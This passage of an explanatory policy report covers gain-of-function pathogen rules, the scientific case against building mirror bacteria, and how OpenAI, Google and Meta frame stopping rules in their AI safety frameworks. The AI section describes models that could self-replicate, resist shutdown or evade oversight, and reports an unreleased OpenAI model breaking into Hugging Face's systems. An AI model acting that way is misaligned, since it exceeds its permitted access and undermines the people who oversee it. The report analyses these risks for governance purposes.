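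Reviewers could not easily settle the matter by calculation either. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a public health researcher, used records of past laboratory infections to estimate the danger from work on virulent, transmissible flu. They put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier replied in 2015 that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on average accident rates, while Fouchier multiplied together the reductions he expected from each precaution. Multiplying quickly gives tiny numbers, which are right only if the precautions do not fail together. Apart from physical barriers such as airlocks, the precautions are all run by people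 and could fail together, so the average rates seem the safer guide.

By 2021, only three projects had reached the health department's reviewers. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it to them.

### The 2024 policy

The requirement that a pathogen be highly virulent turned out to be a mistake. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out that COVID-19 kills only a small share of the people who catch it, yet did enormous damage worldwide because it spreads so easily. They were reporting on a draft from the advisory board that would extend reviews to such pathogens.

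The White House adopted much of this approach in May 2024, in a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as wider than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal. It divided risky research into two categories:

- Category 1 covered work on listed agents and toxins that could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence, drug resistance or a new toxin. The results also had to be open to misuse, with little or no modification, in a way that posed a significant threat.
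- Category 2 covered work expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or to recreate an extinct one. The pathogen had to be likely to spread uncontrollably and to cause at least moderate disease, and the work had to pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security.

An institution and the funding agency reviewed Category 1 projects. According to COGR, an association of research universities, Category 2 projects at NIH also needed approval from a health department committee, and researchers had to report on them twice a year. Approved projects in either category could go ahead under a plan to reduce the risks, so neither category was a ban. Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than earlier guidance but regretted that the public would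 learn little about individual projects.

Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before.

### From review to prohibition

Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research". It means work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or spread, that could have significant consequences for society, and that aims for or achieves one of seven outcomes. These outcomes are almost the same as those in the right-hand column of the table. The order called for suspending federal funding for such research and gave officials 120 days to write a new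 policy, which took them more than 14 months.

The new policy dates from 20 July 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office, confirms that it replaces the 2024 policy. It also replaces the 2017 test. The text from the United States Government (2026) abandons the list of agents and covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food, water or equipment. An experiment loses federal funding if it meets two conditions:

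- it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes;
- it could result in "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or serious losses to farming.

A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Purely computational work remains eligible, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern".

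If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, the funding agency must send it to a new independent body for review before paying for it. Unlike the 2017 reviewers, this body checks that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The researchers must also submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. They may not use this plan to carry out the prohibited work under better safeguards. The policy is close to a categorical stop, and much firmer than Asilomar's position.

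The ban is not quite as firm as it looks. Another footnote asks officials to weigh the value of new vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, which brings back part of the old comparison of risks and benefits. The policy also leaves open whether "could result in" harm refers to the inherent risk of the organism or to the residual risk once it is inside a secure laboratory. If it means inherent risk, the ban covers work on nearly any enhanced human pathogen, but if it means residual risk, a good laboratory could argue that its work is exempt. The rule about plans supports the stricter reading, but the reviewers will have to decide. The ban also applies only to federally funded work. Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but prohibiting that work as well would require a new law.

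Guidance for carrying out the policy was still pending in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set a 120-day deadline for the guidance, 17 November, and kept all suspected projects paused until then. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the guidance as pending and the projects as paused. The policy itself gives the deadline as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, and the later date falls in January 2027.

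### Biological weapons and smallpox

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, goes further than any funding policy. The convention's members commit "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in war. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, the ban depends on purpose, so no amount of containment makes a biological weapon lawful.

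Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention rules out very few laboratory experiments. It does not mention research, and a scientist who makes a flu virus more transmissible to prepare for a pandemic has a peaceful purpose, which the article allows. The Convention also has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining.

The limits on smallpox are much more specific. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia, may now hold the live virus. They need WHO approval for each project. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. WHO also forbids anyone to synthesise the complete genome or put smallpox genes into related viruses.

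The cap applies to every other laboratory, however good its containment. It keeps anyone from holding enough pieces to assemble the virus, and it is easy to check against a laboratory's records. WHO could be this strict because few people need the virus now that the disease no longer exists in nature, and because small fragments are enough for most diagnostic work. The reasoning resembles that behind Schedule 1 for chemicals. But the cap has become easier to evade. The genome sequence is public, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described how they built horsepox, a related virus with an even longer genome, from DNA they ordered by mail.

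### Too vague or too lenient

"Gain of function" covers many experiments, most of them harmless, whereas smallpox is a single virus and it is easy to tell whether a laboratory has it. Researchers routinely adapt human viruses to mice because they need sick mice to test a drug, and doing so alters the viruses' range of hosts. They also grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises. Each experiment matches an outcome on the 2026 list, so whether the government will fund it depends entirely on the condition about consequences for society.

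Scientists who object to the policy can point to what happened after the 2025 order. NIH asked its infectious disease institute for projects that might fall under the definition, and staff there removed those they judged harmless. NIH called this inappropriate in a statement published in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, and its principal deputy director ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research also stopped. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training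 instead of risking a ban on useful research.

People who want firmer rules reply that case-by-case review has let dangerous work through. They point out that few projects reached the 2017 reviewers, and that researchers and their funders decided which ones to refer. They also cite accidents. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape infected nine people and killed one. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Some critics also doubt the benefits. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG DURC policy*, argues from published papers that many risky virology studies cannot produce meaningful results.

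In 2022, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on the original COVID-19 virus, and the combination killed 8 of 10 infected mice. Critics saw a dangerous gain of function because Omicron alone killed none, while the university saw a loss because the original virus had killed all the mice that received it. Both readings were possible because the definition did not state which virus to use for comparison. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, the experiment had not gone through federal review because the university regarded it as privately funded.

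There is solid evidence of accidents, but the well-documented escapes involved natural or old strains, and nobody has confirmed an outbreak from a deliberately enhanced one. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. There is also solid evidence that broad rules stop harmless work, at least on tuberculosis, but warnings that the ban will weaken preparations for the next pandemic are still predictions. Both problems would shrink if the rules tied each experimental outcome to a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic, as Category 2 did in 2024, and also covered privately funded research. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, is unsure what the 2026 wording will do, and in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he describes the possible effects as ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

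## Why did biologists conclude that mirror bacteria should not be built?

The mirror-image microbes covered by the US funding ban of 2026 do not yet exist. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build them, argued that nobody should, even with safeguards. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, made the case, and a 299-page technical report gave the details. This is the clearest example of scientists judging a risk unmitigable before its source exists.

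### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. Living things almost always use only one form of each. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed components. Molecules in a cell have to fit together to work, so a single reversed molecule would usually be useless. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which every molecule is reversed. Its molecules would fit one another again, so it should work as a normal cell does.

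Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium, because it proceeds in small steps and the cell's molecules would all have to be reversed at once. Laboratories are still a long way from making one. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, reported in *Nature* that making a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far, took nearly four years. Zhu's group has also been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, reports that researchers estimate mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years to make and cost about half a billion dollars.

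Research on building mirror cells used to attract funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and first author of the *Science* article, was also working towards mirror cells. She and her colleagues stopped after discussing the dangers with other specialists (Zimmer, 2024).

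### How a mirror bacterium could spread

An escaped mirror bacterium would first need food, and its enzymes would not fit many ordinary nutrients. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Ireland gives fatty acids and some products of fermentation as examples. Adamala and colleagues conclude that many natural environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough of these nutrients. Mirror versions of microbes that feed on carbon dioxide would have little trouble, because carbon dioxide has no handedness either.

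The next obstacle for mirror bacteria would be the immune system. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and through the linings of the gut and lungs, but a healthy body normally kills them. To do so, it has to recognise their molecules, largely by shape. It also cuts foreign proteins into pieces and displays the pieces to trigger antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibody production. If whole mirror bacteria behaved the same way, they could multiply unchecked inside the body. Unlike most pathogens, they would not need to adapt to a particular host, so one strain might infect people, livestock and crops. Adamala and colleagues add that scientists know less about immunity in plants and invertebrates, though it seems to have similar weaknesses.

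Outside the body, viruses called phages kill enormous numbers of bacteria, and predators such as amoebae eat bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to copy the phage's genes, and a mirror cell could not read those genes. This is probably the most secure step in the argument, because it follows directly from the reversed chemistry. Predators might also struggle to digest mirror bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not affect them. With few natural enemies, mirror bacteria could spread even if they grew slowly, and infected animals would carry them to new places. The bacteria would also evolve as they spread.

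Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They give no probability, and one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was too little information for a definitive estimate. The evidence on immunity comes from individual mirror molecules, and nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. The case against building mirror bacteria therefore depends on each step being plausible and on the outcome being irreversible. It does not depend on the worst scenario, because a strain that infected far fewer species could still do unprecedented damage.

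### Why no safeguard seemed good enough

Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, so that escaped cells would starve. Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard. One of them, Farren Isaacs, had led some of the best work on the method. In 2015 his team described an ordinary *E. coli* strain that needed an artificial amino acid, and found no cells that could survive without it among roughly 100 billion. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 100 billion. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so there could still be 30 escapees in every litre. Making the bacterium depend on several nutrients at once would make escape less likely, but not impossible.

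A kill switch is a set of genes that destroys the cell when, for example, a chemical signal disappears. The *Science* article does not mention kill switches, but the same objection applies to them. A mutation that breaks the switch saves the cell that carries it, so the cells that survived an escape would tend to have broken switches.

Physical containment sometimes fails even in high-security laboratories, because people make mistakes and equipment breaks. Health workers stopped the outbreaks that followed the SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004 by finding and isolating patients, but that method would not work against mirror bacteria living in soil and rivers.

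Medicine would help some people. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work, and computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest the same. WHO considers new drugs and vaccines possible, but making and distributing them quickly would be very hard, and the bacteria might become resistant. Protecting every other vulnerable species would probably be impossible. Someone could release mirror phages to attack the bacteria in the wild, but according to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks, these would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

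Deliberate misuse is the hardest problem. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that it might be possible to make mirror bacteria safe from accidental spread, but not secure against misuse. Once any mirror bacterium existed, someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove its built-in safeguards, and others could repeat the published method and leave them out. A better kill switch would not prevent either, because it works only in the strain that contains it.

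These findings combine three of the meanings of "unmitigable" given earlier. Safeguards against accidents exist, but nobody can show that they are reliable enough. The biologists come close to claiming that no remedy could work once a wild population is established, because it would have to reach the whole biosphere. They also argue that the benefits are too small to justify the risk.

### What would change the authors' minds

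Adamala and colleagues want the prohibition to stand "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". The prohibition is categorical because this condition concerns the hazard itself and they explicitly include organisms "with engineered biocontainment measures". A developer could not reopen the question by offering a better safeguard.

Scientists could look for such evidence without building the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules and measuring how strongly the cells react. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that this should not be hard to check with a laboratory and some funding. But the authors do not specify how strong a reaction would count as compelling, so people could disagree about what mixed results mean.

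The biologists want to prevent research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They recommend no new restrictions on making mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for other purposes. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they are promising as drugs because they last longer in the body, whose enzymes cannot easily break them down. Most research on synthetic cells could also continue.

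### Is it too early to draw a line?

Some critics doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington expected mirror organisms to be at a competitive disadvantage against natural ones and compared a ban to banning the transistor. Zhu points to glycans, the complex sugars on the surface of cells. Their handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA, so the immune system might recognise a whole mirror bacterium better than separate mirror proteins. This is a good objection to the argument about immunity, and experiments could test it, but immune recognition would not make the bacteria vulnerable to phages.

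Zhu's larger objection is that banning work on mirror molecules now would be premature, like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Zhu would wait to restrict the work until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Making a mirror version would be much harder, so governments would still have time to act and would know more. By then, scientists might also have developed mirror enzymes that could detect and break down mirror organisms in the environment. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, also warned against restricting research too early.

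The two sides are closer than this suggests. Adamala and colleagues do not propose banning all work on mirror molecules. Zhu does not defend building mirror bacteria, and has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent the creation of anything, of either handedness, that could endanger health or the environment. Adamala told *Nature* that pursuing mirror life was not worth the risk, according to *Smithsonian Magazine*.

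Researchers disagree most about the mirror ribosome. Zhu thinks it could drastically speed up drug discovery by producing mirror proteins in quantity. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Ellington doubted the danger at first, but at a workshop in September 2025 he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Other participants thought large technical obstacles would remain.

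Zhu's checkpoint gives governments time only if mirror components are still primitive when someone builds an ordinary synthetic cell. Adamala and colleagues expect that someone could then use the same method to build a mirror bacterium once the mirror components exist. Every advance towards a mirror ribosome before the ordinary cell is built would therefore shorten the warning the checkpoint is supposed to provide.

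### From warning to policy

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 group, has supported a series of meetings. After a conference at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Conferences followed in Paris that June and in Manchester in September, and organisers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026.

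The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold the September 2025 workshop at which Ellington spoke. The workshop's proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions and make no joint recommendation. Participants disagreed widely about whether mirror cells could survive in nature, and one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Several wanted experiments to narrow the disagreement.

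UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, observed that nobody could enforce it. Charo also warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition, citing a 2015 summit on human genome editing that called for a halt until there was a "societal consensus", which it did not define. This criticism applies less to the *Science* article because it openly proposes a prohibition, but its "compelling evidence" also needs a definition.

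Funding is easier to control. Several American funders have announced that they will not fund attempts to create mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes that funders coordinate to restrict funding for high-risk mirror biology. The US federal funding ban of July 2026 is firmer than most of these measures.

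Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help governments discover a violation or an escape, but it would not give them a way to remove the bacteria from the wild.

### Why agreement was possible

The possible harm is severe and permanent. A flu pandemic eventually ends, but mirror bacteria established in the soil might never disappear, so nobody could learn from a first accident and do better next time. Adamala and colleagues also went through the safeguards one at a time, so anyone who disagrees can try to show that a particular safeguard would work. Zhu has hopes for mirror enzymes but is still far from showing that.

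Timing also helped, because no company had a product to protect and no laboratory had a finished organism to defend, whereas the bird flu researchers did in 2011. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes a rare chance to prevent a threat from emerging. Very few groups could attempt the work, and some of their leaders had signed the warning. The two writers in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. These advantages will shrink as the techniques become cheaper and spread to more laboratories.

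The low value of the organism probably mattered most. Its main proposed use is making mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) mentions that manufacturers might also want it because viruses should not be able to infect it, but few scientists consider this worth the danger. The mirror ribosome is also years away, and few groups could build one. But scientists have not agreed to give up the ribosome, which could be valuable for making drugs and cannot spread by itself.

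## What do AI developers promise to do when safeguards fall short?

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies that build advanced AI models promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its severe risks below an intolerable level. Unlike the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria, these companies had products to lose. The promise is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced as hosts. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level.

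The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. It may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, as long as people can tell when a model has crossed one. The value of the Seoul promise therefore depends on what the companies wrote in their frameworks. OpenAI already had a framework, which it cited in a progress report just before the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). Google and Meta have also published frameworks, and Meta has since rewritten the part about stopping.

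### How OpenAI changed its stopping rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. Testers would rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. OpenAI could continue work to make the model safer whatever the rating.

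OpenAI illustrated the rule with an imaginary case in which its staff discover a better way of prompting and realise that a model will reach the critical level for hacking within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards would keep its risk at the high level or below, and it tightens security against theft. If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they then check the safeguards before training brings the model to the critical level.

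This rule capped residual risk, as the Seoul commitments later did. But the ratings described capabilities, so they were a poor measure of that risk. Training a model to refuse requests would lower its rating in tests, but anyone who stole the model could remove that training and use the capability.

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the second rating. OpenAI now assigns a level to the capability and decides separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

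- Plausible. OpenAI can trace a path from the model to severe harm.
- Measurable. Tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, for the abilities that the harm depends on.
- Severe. At least one realistic scenario reaches the scale of harm above.
- Net new. Nobody could cause this harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could undo it.

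The last criterion selects dangers where people would learn too late from a first accident, which was also a large part of the case against mirror bacteria. The second, that a danger be measurable, is harder to defend as a condition for caution. If nobody can measure a danger, nobody can test the safeguards against it, so it may need a firmer response than the dangers on the list. OpenAI instead puts such dangers in "research categories", where it studies them further. One is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. Under the 2023 version, a model that could survive and replicate on its own would have counted as critical, which could have stopped its development. Under version 2 that ability no longer triggers a halt, though OpenAI says it could return the ability to the tracked list. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework entirely.

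Three areas remain, each with two levels.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish using connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
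| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

OpenAI requires a model that reaches High to have strong security and, in biology and cybersecurity, adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In all three areas, essentially the same rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

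Specifying a safeguard means writing down what it must do, which takes less work than building it and showing that it works. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI does require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The two passages are consistent if OpenAI must stop until it has written the standard, and may then continue once it judges that its safeguards meet that standard. Both this halt and the one in 2023 are conditional pauses, but ending the 2023 pause depended on reaching a stated level of risk, while ending this one depends on meeting a standard that OpenAI had not yet written.

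OpenAI has also changed which capabilities trigger the halt. In 2023, a model reached the Critical level for hacking only if it could find flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, which a model could achieve much sooner. The Critical level for biology and chemistry became harder to reach, because version 2 dropped the clause covering models that let anyone make a known weapon. For self-improvement, one of the two signs of the Critical level is several months of very fast progress, which OpenAI could observe only after the acceleration had been under way for some time. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, should give an earlier warning.

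At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before each release. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. Its listed options do not include refusing a model because no safeguard would be enough. Koessler and colleagues' loop also omits this option. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

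### Whether OpenAI has a newer version

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers much smaller disasters than the earlier framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its rule for release is equally conditional, since OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The new document did not replace the earlier framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

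Version 2 of OpenAI's framework may soon be replaced. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting had begun. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave a model that rating for the first time on 1 September, still linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage. OpenAI contains models during research, monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. A new stopping rule would have to cover all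 of these stages, because a model rated Critical is dangerous even before release.

### Google's rules bind release more tightly than development

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, also covers the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google defines them for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Of the two levels defined so far, one covers help with smaller-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot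 rule out their undermining human control.

Google tests models for early signs that they are approaching these levels. For the critical levels, it sets "alert thresholds" somewhat lower so it has time to respond. When a model reaches a level, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and at a critical level they must also write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google calls this decision the risk acceptance determination, and its conditions differ by activity.

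| Condition | Release to outsiders | Use inside Google | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring and refusal training | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards for models that could automate AI research or evade oversight | Required | Required for high-risk uses | Not required |
| Adequate security for the model's weights | Required | Required | Required |

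A Google model could therefore reach the critical level for biological weapons and stay in development with no working safeguards against misuse, as long as its weights were secure enough. Google reasons that misuse requires a user, and it believes background checks and access restrictions already address the danger from its own staff. This makes sense for misuse by people, but a capable model can also do harm while developers are still testing it. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any customer's involvement. Google's conditions for high-risk internal use would cover some such cases, but Google says they do not apply to further development.

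Security is the only condition that could halt development, and Google has wide discretion in applying it. Google borrows its security levels from RAND, an American research institute. It recommends a little more than level 2 for misuse dangers, level 3 for a model that has greatly accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully replace a team of Google's AI researchers. But it may accept a lower level if it considers the protection adequate, sometimes by comparison with rival models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Publishing the weights of a model that has reached a misuse threshold would still require safeguards that reduce the risk of release, which is much harder to achieve when users can remove the safeguards.

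Cost also influences the recommended security levels. Google acknowledges that well-resourced governments might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it advises against stronger security partly because of "the resulting costs to innovation". One of the four meanings of "unmitigable" discussed earlier was that good safeguards cost more than the capability is worth. In that situation, a company can give up the capability or accept weaker safeguards, and here Google accepts weaker safeguards. Google argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft. That forecast may be right, but it depends on defenders that Google does not control.

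Google says it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That would be useful because a government might be able to do something that Google cannot, but it does not commit Google to stop building or deploying the model.

### What Meta took out

Meta once had the bluntest rule of the three. In February 2025, it adopted version 1.1 of its framework, which listed "threat scenarios" such as an automated break-in to a company network with the best available protection (Meta, 2025). A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta wrote that it would then "stop development". Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of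 April 2026, drops that phrase and commits Meta only to carrying out the measures in a table, which has also changed.

| | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Models that count as critical | Those that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, where the risk cannot be mitigated in the planned deployment | The same, and also those that could substantially contribute to a scenario during further development |
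| Condition for developing a critical model | Meta has identified adequate safeguards | Catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls, which senior managers oversee |
| Label for high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Condition for releasing a high-risk model | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Meta has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

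Under Meta's new labels, staff continue with safeguards in cases where the old labels required them to stop. But Meta described the old stop as a pause, and version 1.1 did not require it to abandon any model permanently. Staff would first try to reduce the risk to moderate. They would then look for other barriers that might prevent the catastrophe, such as a laboratory skill that the model does not supply. If they found any, Meta would add them to its framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, perhaps at a lower level. Otherwise, development would wait until Meta had identified adequate safeguards.

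Parts of version 2 are stricter than version 1.1. In the text accompanying the table, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after completing its risk assessments and defining, implementing and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Version 1.1 required only that these safeguards be identified. Version 2 also covers loss of control over AI, which version 1.1 did not, and some of its hacking scenarios involve targets with ordinary defences instead of the best available.

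The accompanying text also says that the security needed for some critical models, including strict limits on who may handle the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more people to work with the model. These models include those that pose new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate or bound with current methods. This case is close to the third meaning of "unmitigable", in which safeguards may exist but nobody can show that they are good enough. Taken literally, the passage would require Meta to stop working on such a model, possibly indefinitely.

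Meta does not draw that conclusion. It returns at once to the conditions under which development may continue, and the table's condition is looser than the text's, since "acceptable levels" need not mean moderate. Staff could cite the text to halt a project or the table to continue it. Version 2 demands more proof before work resumes but gives staff a weaker instruction to stop. The weaker instruction probably matters more in a dispute under commercial pressure, because the earlier wording, "stop development", is hard to misread.

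### Is any capability off limits?

None of the three companies' current frameworks names a capability that the company would refuse to build regardless of safeguards. Under each framework, when a model crosses a threshold, the company looks for safeguards and delays work or release until it considers them adequate. The promise made in Seoul not to develop a model at all if safeguards "cannot" keep the risk low has become a promise to wait until they do.

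The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported red lines that no safeguard would justify crossing. OpenAI's Critical level first requires a halt, but OpenAI says the halt ends once it has specified the right safeguards. The level therefore marks a point where OpenAI needs better safeguards, rather than a red line.

The frameworks also have no test that could produce a true red line. The chemical weapons schedules and the case against mirror bacteria both depend partly on low usefulness. OpenAI's five criteria, and the four Meta uses that partly inspired them, concern the danger of a capability and don't measure how much legitimate use it has. A company could apply them perfectly and still not know which dangerous capabilities the world could easily do without.

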